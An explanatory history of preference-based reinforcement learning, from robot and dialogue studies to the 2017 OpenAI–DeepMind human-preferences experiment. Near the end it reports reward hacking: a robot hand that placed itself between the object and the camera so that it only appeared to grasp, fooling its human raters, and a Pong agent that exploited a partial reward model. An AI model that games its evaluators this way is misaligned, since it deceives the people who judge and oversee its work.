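Akrour and colleagues took the idea of expected utility of selection (EUS) from research on recommending products. With hundreds of states, there are too many plausible weights to average over, so APRIL solves the ranking problem only twice for each candidate, once assuming the expert will prefer it and once assuming the expert will reject it. An answer counts for less if it is hard to reconcile with the earlier rankings.

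Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a simulation of cancer treatment, in which the policy sets a patient's monthly drug dose. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration. That method found the best policy in the second round on the cancer task and after about seven rounds on Mountain Car. Averaged over 101 runs, APRIL caught up on both tasks without a demonstration after 15 better-or-worse rankings. A formula again supplied the rankings.

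### Comparing short clips

APRIL still required the expert to watch whole runs. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli considered this too demanding in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). They worked at Oregon State University with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. Their method had the expert compare two short clips that began in the same situation, so the expert also didn't have to judge a robot that started next to the table against one that started in the hall. A clip lasted ten steps in Mountain Car and 300 in a bicycle-balancing task, where 300 steps came to a few seconds of riding.

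Their method has no reward model. Wilson and colleagues supposed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like it. Let d(A) be the average distance between clip A and what the target policy would have done from the same start. The probability that the expert prefers clip A to clip B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((d(B) − d(A)) / σ)

Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which gives 50% when the two clips are equally close to the target, and σ sets how often the expert errs. The program uses the answers to infer which policies could plausibly be the target. Assuming that the expert prefers the clip closer to the target is a stronger assumption than the one behind a reward model, because a clip that reaches the goal by an unexpected route may look unlike the target and lose the comparison.

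Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing questions. In the first, the program draws two plausible policies at random and asks about them only if they behave differently enough from the same start. In the second, it compares many possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change its probability estimates most, which took about ten times as much computing. On Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen the second way did as well as more than 500 random ones, many of which showed the expert two nearly identical clips.

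The advantage was much smaller on other tasks. When a two-part robot had to swing itself into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough. The method also needed a simulator that could start from any situation, and some idea of which situations were worth asking about. On the bicycle task, Wilson and colleagues started clips only from nearly balanced positions, since most others lead to a fall whatever the rider does. In all of these tests, a program that knew the target policy acted as the judge.

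OpenAI and DeepMind also used pairs of short clips in their 2017 experiment.

### Judges who make mistakes

The French group then moved to a real robot. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained a small wheeled robot called an e-puck to drive up to another robot that had its lights on, as a first step towards docking. After each run, a person activated the robot's front sensors to signal "better" or its back sensors to signal "worse".

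Akrour and colleagues defined 16 states by hand to represent what the robot sensed. Fifteen of them each paired one of five distances to the lights with one of three directions, and the sixteenth meant that no lights were in sight. Akrour and colleagues also judged the robot's runs themselves. In all five training sessions, the robot had learned to reach its target after five judgements. In one session, the judge mistakenly preferred a run that spent much less time at the target, which sent the robot's learning in the wrong direction until the next judgement corrected it.

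The e-puck study arguably counts as RLHF in the narrow sense. People compared behaviours, the program fitted weights to their choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, policy iteration, used those weights as the reward for each state. Policy iteration did need a table, supplied in advance, of how each action was likely to change the robot's state, and the reward model consisted of only 16 numbers. But the whole experiment ran on a physical robot, several years before the experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind.

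Real judgements were messier than simulated ones. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag report that APRIL had ignored errors in the expert's answers, which was unworkable on a robot. Sometimes both runs were equally bad, so they added a third answer, "neither better nor worse", which the person gave through the side sensors.

The fullest version of the method appeared a year later. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, treated the user's mistakes as something to model. Let z be the true difference in value between two behaviours, and δ the smallest difference that the user can always recognise. If z is larger than δ in either direction, the user answers correctly. Otherwise the probability of choosing the first behaviour is

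P = ½ + z / (2δ)

When δ is 0.5, a user comparing two behaviours that differ by 0.1 picks the better one only 60% of the time. Because δ is unknown, the program averages over a range of values. A higher upper limit on that range allows for the possibility that the user might be less reliable.

Akrour and colleagues found that this setting affected how many mistakes users made as well as how quickly the program learned. They simulated users of equal ability and varied only how reliable the program assumed their answers to be. When the program underrated users' reliability, it learned slowly from their answers and kept showing them poor behaviours that were hard to tell apart, so they made more mistakes. When it treated a competent user as reliable, it improved quickly and its later questions were easier.

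The method needed few answers. A simulated cart learned to balance a pole after two answers on average, where Wilson and colleagues had needed about 15. The bicycle took 15 answers instead of about 20, and finding a goal on a grid of 25 squares took 30. Nao, a humanoid robot, learned to reach a target posture such as a raised hand after 10 answers when the task had 13 states and after 24 when it had 20.

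The cart result is less impressive than it looks. Before anyone judged its behaviour, the program had been trained on 33,000 examples of how the cart responds to each action. It also described behaviour with only nine features, each measuring how much time the pole spent near one combination of angle and speed. A person had already included a feature for a combination close to perfect balance, and two answers were enough to pick it out as the right one.

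### Chess annotations and the price of a death

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues write in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2014) that the idea appeared "simultaneously and independently" in two papers of 2011. One was by Akrour and colleagues, and the other was by Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park, who worked in Darmstadt and Marburg. Cheng and Hüllermeier also co-wrote the 2014 paper, so this isn't a neutral account. But both 2011 papers appeared in the same volume of conference proceedings, which left little time for either group to copy the other. The fact that two groups with different problems in mind reached the idea in the same year is good evidence that it did not depend on any one team.

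The German group started from the fact that experts usually give qualitative advice. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of chess commentators, who mark moves with symbols from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and positions with symbols for verdicts such as "white has the upper hand". Nobody can say how many wins such a verdict is worth, but it is clearly better for white than "equal chances". The programs that had learned chess by reinforcement learning trained only against themselves and ignored these annotations. Fürnkranz and colleagues used chess as an illustration and did not train a chess program.

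Their other example was chemotherapy. Earlier researchers had used reinforcement learning to plan treatment for simulated patients, which required putting numbers on tumour growth, side effects and death. They set the reward for a patient's death at −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues objected that such a number is arbitrary and will always be open to dispute, although it strongly influences the treatment the program learns.

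They replaced the numbers with three rules. A treatment the patient survives is better than one that kills the patient. When the patient survives both treatments, one is better if it is at least as good as the other on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. In all other cases, including when the patient dies under both, the program makes no comparison.

The program tried each possible dose on a simulated patient, followed its current policy for the remaining months, and compared the results in pairs. From these comparisons it learned to rank the doses for a patient in any condition, and its new policy was to give the top-ranked dose. After training on 1,000 simulated patients, it produced a lower death rate on 200 new ones than any fixed dose or doses chosen at random.

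Learning from comparisons also made better use of data, even on tasks with an ordinary reward. The method that Fürnkranz and colleagues built on could learn from a situation only if one action was clearly better than all the others. With nine actions available, that was true of 27% of situations in a pole-balancing task and 15% in Mountain Car. Comparisons needed only one pair of actions that clearly differed, which occurred in 78% of situations in the pole-balancing task and 54% in Mountain Car. This gave any reinforcement learning researcher a reason to be interested in preferences, even without a person involved.

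Busa-Fekete and colleagues extended the work to a search over whole policies. Preferences between policies can also form a cycle, so they ranked each policy by how many others it beat, a rule borrowed from voting theory.

When Busa-Fekete and colleagues made the simulated disease less deadly, the two preference-based methods kept more patients alive than any of the alternatives. But they scored no better than fixed or random doses on the hand-written reward, which gave −60 for a death. The team concluded that the reward did not capture the real objective. Safety researchers worry about the same kind of failure, which arose here in a study of treatment planning.

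The preferences in these medical studies came from formulas applied to simulated patients, with no doctor involved. The German group wanted to avoid reducing preferences to a single number, while RLHF converts comparisons into scores. The French work is therefore the closer ancestor of RLHF, though both groups are now usually counted as part of the same field.

### A field with its own surveys

By 2014 a third line of work had begun in Darmstadt, on robot arms. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) set out to teach a robot to grasp objects, a task with no reliable measure of success. They warned that rewards written by hand often lead to "undesired emergent behavior". An expert assessed only some of the robot's attempts, and a reward model learned from those assessments while the robot learned to grasp. The learned reward also worked on a similar task.

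In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) had an expert give ratings rather than comparisons. Their reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, so the program could identify where another rating would help. They also used the system to teach a real robot to swing up a pendulum. This work meets the narrow definition of RLHF too.

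In 2013 researchers in the area held a workshop at a European machine learning conference, called "Reinforcement Learning from Generalized Feedback: Beyond Numeric Rewards". Wirth and Fürnkranz presented a preliminary survey there, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that the subject had become popular but that it was still unclear exactly what preference learning was and how it related to the rest of reinforcement learning.

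*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) covers the field in 46 pages. Its four authors submitted it in December 2016, about six months before OpenAI and DeepMind published their experiment. The French and German groups had partly merged by then, since Akrour had taken a job in Darmstadt after finishing his doctorate and worked on the survey. Christian Wirth, its lead author, defended a doctoral thesis on the same subject in Darmstadt in June 2017.

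In 2016, a researcher who wanted to train a policy from human comparisons could choose from several published methods. Their developers had wanted to control swarms, plan treatments and teach robots to grasp, and they justified the work by saying that rewards were hard to write and expert time was scarce. This is the strongest evidence there is that learning from human comparisons would have existed without safety research, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone would have scaled it up.

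### Hand-built features, small tasks and few raters

Most of these systems could learn from so few answers because someone had already simplified the task. The e-puck had 16 states, the cart had nine features, and the bicycle in Wilson and colleagues' study had 20. The automatic descriptions of 2011 were meant to avoid this, but they worked with eight short-range sensors and produced up to a thousand states. Akrour and colleagues named the growth in the number of states as the main limitation of their approach. A camera image has many thousands of values, and grouping images into states by how much those values differ would produce an enormous list with little information about what the robot was doing.

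The obvious alternative was a neural network that learned its own features from the images, but this would have required far more judgements. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues had aimed to use between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, because they assumed that one busy expert would provide them all. Nearly every later advance in this line of work reduced the number further. That was sensible for laboratory robots, but training a large network would have meant paying people for thousands of comparisons, and nothing in the results on mazes, carts and pendulums suggested that the expense would be worthwhile.

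A computer could also already score the tasks. This made experiments easy to repeat, so Akrour and colleagues could average over 41 or 101 runs. But a simulated judge doesn't reproduce human boredom, changes of mind or disagreements between judges, and it makes only the errors its designers gave it. The e-puck and grasping experiments used small numbers of people. No study in this group tested whether people with no stake in the research could train a system by comparing examples of its behaviour.

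Akrour and colleagues were working on a small scale in 2014. They planned to test whether the Nao robot could learn to grasp a soft plastic cup, using its camera to make up for having no sense of touch.

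## Search, translation and dialogue systems trained on human judgements

The robotics researchers designed their methods for a single expert with little time to give feedback. Search engines had millions of users whose clicks showed which results they preferred, and researchers were learning from those clicks years before anyone ranked robot behaviour. Groups working on dialogue and translation later tried to learn from their own users' judgements to get better products and cheaper training data, and some of them came close to RLHF.

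### Clicks as comparisons

Earlier methods for training search engines needed experts to judge which pages were relevant. This was expensive, and ordinary users rarely give an opinion when asked. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) proposed training on users' clicks, which a search engine can record at almost no cost.

A click can show that a user preferred a result to the ones skipped above it, but not that the result is good. Users seldom look far down the list and may never see the best result. Joachims pointed to data from an earlier search engine that had used three ranking methods of clearly different quality. Users clicked at almost the same average position with all three. Someone who clicks on results 1, 3 and 7 has presumably read 2, 4, 5 and 6 and passed over them. This gives five comparisons: 3 is better than 2, and 7 is better than 2, 4, 5 and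 6.

Joachims fitted a weighted sum of features to these comparisons. The features described how well a page matched a query, and included whether Google ranked the page in the top ten and how closely its title matched the query. Akrour and colleagues later used the same fitting method for robots.

About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used the system in place of their normal search engine, and it learned from 260 of their queries. Joachims then merged its results with Google's into one list, without showing which engine each result came from. People clicked on more of the learned system's results on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13. The other 46 queries were ties or drew no clicks. All the users belonged to one AI group and often searched for scientific papers, so the experiment is stronger evidence for fitting a ranking to a particular audience than for the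 learned system being a better search engine for everyone.

This kind of learning had an immediate commercial use. Joachims noted that the search engine Direct Hit already used clicks, through an unpublished method. But a search engine only has to score and sort existing pages, so it doesn't need reinforcement learning.

### Conversations that people rated afterwards

By 2012 dialogue researchers had been using reinforcement learning for more than a decade, usually with a hand-written reward that subtracted a point for each turn and added a large bonus for success. That reward suits a system that books tables, but some conversations have no task to complete. Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues at NTT, the Japanese telephone company, wanted to build a program that was good at listening. Writing dialogue rules by hand cost too much, so they had collected conversations between people, along with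 satisfaction ratings.

Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012), in *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, inferred a reward from human ratings of conversations. Two people who had not taken part rated each of 1,259 conversations on a seven-point scale for how well heard they would have felt. Because people use such a scale differently, Sugiyama and colleagues kept only the order of the ratings. This also produced a lot of data, since 700 rated conversations gave about 150,000 ordered pairs.

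The program labelled each remark by type, such as a question or an expression of sympathy. It started with a guess at the reward for moving from one type of user remark to another and used it to score every conversation. Whenever the scores put two conversations in the wrong order, it adjusted the reward to reduce the error and scored them all again.

The learned scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the ratings of an annotator whose judgements were not used to train the program. The correlation between the two annotators was itself only 0.21. When Sugiyama and colleagues kept just the conversations on which the annotators nearly agreed, the program's correlation rose to 0.36 and the annotators' to 0.82. The program still did better than the two methods they compared it with, but nobody held a conversation with a system trained on its reward.

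In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) treated ratings of dialogues with a voice appointment-booking system as numerical scores. Their team included researchers from Orange, the French telephone company. The team argued that rating each dialogue once was less work than comparing every pair, which they thought the method of Akrour and colleagues required. They also argued that a company could ask someone to rate logs it already had.

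The method treated a user's rating of a dialogue as the sum of the rewards earned during it, plus some error. Suppose a dialogue with a successful booking and one misunderstanding gets a rating of 8, and one with a booking and three misunderstandings gets 4. If only these events matter and later rewards count in full, the two extra misunderstandings lower the rating by 4 points, so each is worth −2 and the booking is worth 10. With more dialogues, the program looks for the rewards that minimise the squared error.

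El Asri and colleagues took 1,734 conversations that real users had rated from 1 to 10 and fitted a formula that predicted a user's score from facts such as the number of turns and whether the task succeeded. They then simulated both the system and its users, and used the formula to rate the simulated dialogues. After learning a reward from 1,500 of these dialogues, the system had an average predicted rating of 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a hand-written policy. It needed 4.8 turns instead of 6.5, but its score for completing the task fell from 0.88 to 0.79. Because the same formula produced both the training scores and the final ones, part of the small gain in rating could come from errors in the formula.

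### A reward model trained during live calls

A group at Cambridge used real people throughout. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a telephone system that gave information about local restaurants. They recruited callers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After each call the system went through four steps:

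1. A neural network, trained beforehand on 8,565 calls without ratings, reduced the call to 64 numbers.
2. The reward model used these numbers to predict the probability that the caller had found everything they were looking for.
3. If the probability was between 15% and 85%, the system asked the caller and updated the reward model with the answer. Otherwise it relied on the prediction. (It asked more often during the first 50 calls.)
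4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updated the policy, with a reward of 20 for success minus 1 for each turn. A successful call of six turns earned 14 points and a failed one −6.

Su and colleagues trained three policies on 850 calls each. The system asked for feedback 454 times, about 150 times per policy. Over the last 350 calls, 90.9% of callers reported success, compared with 87.1% for a version that asked every caller and treated every answer as correct. The reward model did better with fewer answers because it allowed for mistakes in them. However, among the calls it judged without asking, it failed to recognise about half of those that callers considered unsuccessful.

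This research had practical motives. Users dislike constant questions and often answer them carelessly, and a simulator of users takes a lot of effort to build. The UK's engineering research council funded part of the research.

The system built by Su and colleagues used RLHF in the narrow sense, about a year before the experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind. Unlike the robotics studies, it relied on strangers with no stake in the research. It differed from later RLHF mainly in that callers gave yes-or-no answers instead of comparisons, and the policy chose among only 20 kinds of action, which templates turned into sentences. Su and colleagues knew that people find comparisons easier than scores, but they thought asking users to rank pairs of dialogues would cost too much.

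The dialogue researchers drew partly on research by the robotics groups. El Asri and colleagues discussed the work of Akrour and colleagues, and Su and colleagues cited both the German group's 2011 paper and the Darmstadt work on a grasping robot. So the idea had spread from robotics to dialogue systems by 2016 without help from safety researchers.

### Learning to translate from a single score

A translation system is more like a modern chatbot than a search engine is, because it composes its own sentences. Such systems normally learn from reference translations written by people. Users of a translation website won't write reference translations, but they might rate the translations they get.

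Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, developed a method for this situation. The word "bandit" comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler learns what one machine pays and nothing about the others. The program picks a translation at random, favouring those it currently considers good, and receives a loss between 0 for perfect and 1 for worthless. It then changes its weights w:

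w ← w − α Δ (φ − φ̄)

Δ is the loss, α is the step size, φ lists the features of the chosen translation, and φ̄ is their average over all the translations the program might have chosen. Suppose a feature has the value 3 in the chosen translation and 2 on average, the loss is 0.6 and the step size is 0.1. The weight on that feature falls by 0.1 × 0.6 × (3 − 2), or 0.06, which makes similar translations less likely. If the translation is perfect, the loss is zero and the weights don't change. The program updates its policy directly from the score, without a reward model.

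Sokolov and colleagues computed these scores with BLEU instead of collecting them from people. BLEU automatically measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference, which they hid from the program. They started with a system trained on European Parliament proceedings and adapted it to news commentary, which raised its BLEU score from 25.8 to 27.1 out of 100. A system trained on reference translations of news commentary scored 28.5. They also tried a method based on comparisons, adapted from one that Joachims had helped develop. It scored slightly higher, at 27.3, but they preferred single ratings because comparisons need twice as much feedback and users might not give it.

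Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé and Jordan Boyd-Graber did similar work with a neural network in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017). They too simulated the ratings, and they used an actor-critic method that estimated future reward word by word. The paper came out within months of the one by OpenAI and DeepMind, probably too soon to have been based on it.

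### What eBay's customers taught a translation system

The first test with real users came from the online marketplace eBay, which translated product titles from English into Spanish and invited shoppers to rate each translation out of five stars. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) draws on 148,000 of these ratings, covering about 69,000 titles. The paper describes such feedback as a "gold mine" because it was cheap and plentiful.

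Training on the ratings did not improve the system, which scored 28.4 on BLEU before and between 28.2 and 28.4 afterwards. Ratings shuffled at random worked just as well. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their scores did not correlate with the shoppers'. Shoppers may have been rating the product, the picture or the whole purchase rather than the translation. The experts didn't agree much with one another either, perhaps because a product title is often a string of keywords.

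Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a reward model on the star ratings. The translation system learned to raise its predicted rating, but its translations did not improve, because the reward model gave high scores to translations with serious faults. Christiano and colleagues tried to correct this kind of error by collecting new judgements during training, but the eBay team had only a fixed log of old ratings.

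Clicks worked better, as they had in search. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the team assumed that words from the search belonged in the translation. They rewarded the system for using those words, based on about 164,000 such clicks. Because this reward alone would have taught the system to write only search terms, they combined it with ordinary training on existing translations. BLEU rose to 34.5, and the share of a title's words that matched the search rose from 46% to 68%.

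Most of that improvement came from imitating the translations that eBay's older system had produced. Without any feedback, this gave a BLEU score of 34.4 and a word match of 63%. The clicks added the last 0.1 points of BLEU and five percentage points of word match.

This study is fairly good evidence that translation researchers worked independently of the OpenAI and DeepMind paper. It appeared in April 2018 but does not cite that paper, and it grew out of the earlier work by Sokolov and Riezler. The researchers planned to update eBay's translation system regularly with batches of data on user behaviour.

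### Eight hundred translations rated with care

After the eBay study, the Heidelberg researchers asked whether better ratings would help. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited 30 university students who knew German and English. Sixteen rated 800 translations of TED talks on a five-point scale, and the other 14 compared the same translations in pairs.

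Comparisons of translations were no more reliable than ratings. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, students' agreement with each other was 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for ratings. The figure for ratings rose to 0.28 once the researchers corrected for students who gave generally high or low marks. Students agreed with their own earlier answers somewhat more often when comparing, but there were so few students that the difference could be due to chance. Two translations with different faults are hard to rank, and a comparison doesn't show whether both are good or both are bad.

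The team trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, then used each to train the translation system:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Before feedback | 27.0 |
| Students' ratings used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 |
| Unlimited automatic scores computed from references | 32.5 |

A reward model more than doubled the benefit of the same ratings, because it could score new translations that no student had seen. However, 800 translations were too few to train the model on their own, so the team added 90,000 examples scored automatically against reference translations. The students rated only the original translations, so nobody checked whether people preferred the improved system's output.

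The May 2018 paper by Kreutzer and colleagues is much closer to modern RLHF than the eBay work, but it is weaker evidence that these methods developed independently of safety research. Kreutzer and colleagues took their formula for comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, from Christiano and colleagues and cited TAMER as an earlier example of the same approach. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the name RLHF to papers from 2021 and 2022, but Kreutzer and colleagues were already calling "RL from human feedback" a growing area in 2018.

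### Chatbots and summaries in 2019

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on recorded conversations with people. They wanted systems to learn from ordinary interaction, so they based the reward on signs such as the sentiment of a user's replies and the length of the conversation. Their algorithm started from a pre-trained language model and penalised the chatbot for diverging too far from it. People then chatted with the trained chatbots.

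Some researchers trained summarisers on an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, but people often disliked summaries that scored well on it. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Florian Böhm and colleagues instead fitted a reward model to human ratings of 2,500 summaries and trained a summariser against it by reinforcement learning. Human judges rated the resulting summaries above those of the systems trained on the automatic measure.

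Both groups wanted systems that people would like better. But they published two years after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, so their work provides little evidence of what would have happened without that paper. OpenAI was also working on summarisation by then.

### How near these groups came

Of the systems in the table below, only the Cambridge restaurant system closed the whole loop with real people. Each of the others lacked at least one part of it:

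| Study | Reward model | Reinforcement learning | New human judgements during training | People used the trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joachims | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sugiyama and colleagues | Yes | Offline test only | No | No |
| El Asri and colleagues | Yes | In simulation | No | No |
| Su and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sokolov and colleagues | No | Yes | Simulated | No |
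| Kreutzer and colleagues (eBay) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues (students) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Researchers in search, translation and dialogue all had access to reinforcement learning algorithms, and by 2016 a dialogue researcher could read about reward models in several places. But they lacked a reason to spend heavily on human judgements. In translation, reference translations promised larger improvements than ratings did. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler gained 1.1 BLEU points from their students' ratings and estimated that reference translations of the same talks would have added up to 7. A company with money for human labour would sensibly have spent it on translators.

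These systems also lacked large language models already trained on general text. The Heidelberg translation system learned from 5.9 million sentence pairs and could only translate German into English. Feedback can make such a system's translations somewhat better but cannot bring out new uses. A general model can produce many kinds of answer to the same request, good and bad, so a reward that favours the good ones is much more useful.

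No group collected a large number of careful judgements. eBay's 148,000 ratings came from shoppers who had no instructions, while Heidelberg gave instructions to its raters but had only 30 of them, all students. Paying trained people for tens of thousands of judgements would have fixed this, but a university department would have struggled to fund that from a research grant. eBay and the telephone companies could have afforded it, but they used translation and dialogue to sell goods or handle calls, and none of them had a product whose value depended entirely on answering questions well.

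In 2018, the translation researchers Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler wrote that their results pointed to "a great potential for applications at larger scale". Two and a half years later, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) still described the question of how best to learn from real-world human feedback as "scarcely researched".

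## The 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind

By 2017 deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, could learn Atari games from the screen and control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. But a program had to supply the score. In June, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which tested whether people's choices between short clips could replace the score.

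### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues ran the three steps of RLHF at the same time, as separate processes. One trained the policy, another sent people pairs of clips to compare, and the third fitted the reward model to the answers collected so far.

No process waits for another, so the policy keeps training on the current version of the reward model while a contractor thinks or takes a break. This saves time, but the reward keeps changing while the policy is learning to maximise it. The team therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards higher expected reward and had already worked on problems with changing rewards.

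Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The team chose this length based on how long people took to compare clips. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, while the time they needed for longer clips grew roughly in proportion to the clips' length. The team tried to use the shortest clips for which time and length were roughly proportional. The person could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the program discarded pairs that the person couldn't compare.

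The program requested most of its comparisons early in training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of them showed an untrained policy moving at random. The rate of requests then fell gradually, to half its starting level after two million steps. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward from the start and left some comparisons for behaviour it learned later.

### Choosing questions and allowing for mistakes

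A single neural network can predict a preference confidently even when it has seen nothing similar. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their scores to get the reward. Disagreement among the three showed where the reward model was unsure. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs with the most disagreement. For example, if the networks gave the left-hand clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred in one pair, and 72%, 70% and 68% in another, the program chose the first pair.

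The team also changed the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for careless answers, by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Where the ordinary formula predicts that a person picks the better clip 73% of the time, the adjusted prediction is

0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71

The prediction never goes above 95%, however far apart the scores are, which limits the effect of an accidental key press. If one clip scores 10 points more than the other and the person presses the wrong key, the training penalty is about 10 under the ordinary formula and about 3 under the adjusted one. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues had assumed that users make no mistakes once the difference is large enough. That is optimistic, because someone who has been clicking for an hour may press the wrong key even when the difference is large.

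### Results on robots and Atari games

As in most earlier work, the main tests used tasks with a score, which the team hid from the learner. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also kept episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because the system could have learned from the ending that falling mattered. For comparison, they ran the same method with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

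Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm did most of the judging. They took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to five hours per task. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen", followed by an explanation of what that meant for each task. For one running robot, it meant moving to the right as fast as possible. These instructions came close to stating the hidden reward, so the scored tests mainly show that people could pass on a simple goal through comparisons.

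On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as effective as the simulated judge's to equally effective, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers worked better, apparently because the instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Each task had only one run with human feedback, and one of the researchers did the judging for two of the eight, so small differences between people and the simulated judge don't mean much.

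With 1,400 simulated answers, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes learning easier. One peer reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying because the simulated answers contained no information beyond the true reward.

The Atari results were mixed. Contractors gave 5,500 comparisons per game, which often worked about as well as 3,300 from the simulated judge. With the simulated judge, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. Its scores on Space Invaders and Breakout improved but never caught up. With human feedback, the system did not get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning.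 A system that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points, but the contractors also rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), described the failures more bluntly, saying that the method did not work at all on Q*bert and Breakout.

### Backflips and a hand that only seemed to grasp

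The researchers also taught behaviours for which no score existed, judging the attempts themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic after about 1,300. OpenAI reported that the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience, and that its staff had also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked but produced a less elegant result.

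These tests are closest to the method's real purpose. The evidence for them is also the least formal, because the researchers judged success by watching their own videos, although a backflip is easy to recognise.

In a grasping task, a robot was supposed to pick up an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. More comparisons from the same view would probably have made the problem worse, because the judges preferred the clips that fooled them.

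### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with the simulated judge, removing one part of the method at a time. Collecting all the comparisons at the start caused some of the strangest failures. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played the same rally forever. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and no later comparisons corrected it once the policy began to exploit what it had missed.

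Replacing clips with single frames also hurt performance on the robot tasks. Longer clips gave more information per question, though less per frame. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where rewards varied widely in size. On Atari, where the team had reduced every reward to roughly positive, negative or zero, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

Choosing pairs by how much the reward predictors disagreed about them did worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random. The team called the method a crude approximation and said that a better one would estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour and colleagues had tried to do in 2012.

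So the parts that mattered most were repeated questioning and the comparison of clips, and both had appeared in earlier work.

### About $60 a game

Training on an Atari game took about a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, which cost about $25 at $700 a month. The 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the reward model had cut the human work roughly a thousandfold. Without that saving, the labour would have cost about $36,000 a game.

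The 2017 team concluded that reducing human feedback further would bring diminishing returns, because the feedback now cost about as much as the computing. Halving the number of comparisons would save only $18 of the $61 total. Earlier researchers had treated each answer as precious, but the 2017 team calculated the cost of an answer and found that they could afford thousands.

Christiano and colleagues reported in their published abstract that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the system's behaviour. By a rough count, the figure for Atari was higher, at about 0.55%. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 of the 50 million steps. A later version of the abstract gives the figure as "less than 1%", which is consistent with this estimate.

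The cost estimate applies to tasks that an untrained person can judge in a few seconds. Leike and colleagues wrote that the method would need less feedback before it could work on real-world problems. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) similarly said that cooking a meal or sending emails would need more feedback and could become expensive. Checking whether an email serves its purpose also takes longer than watching a second of Pong.

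### What the team took from earlier work

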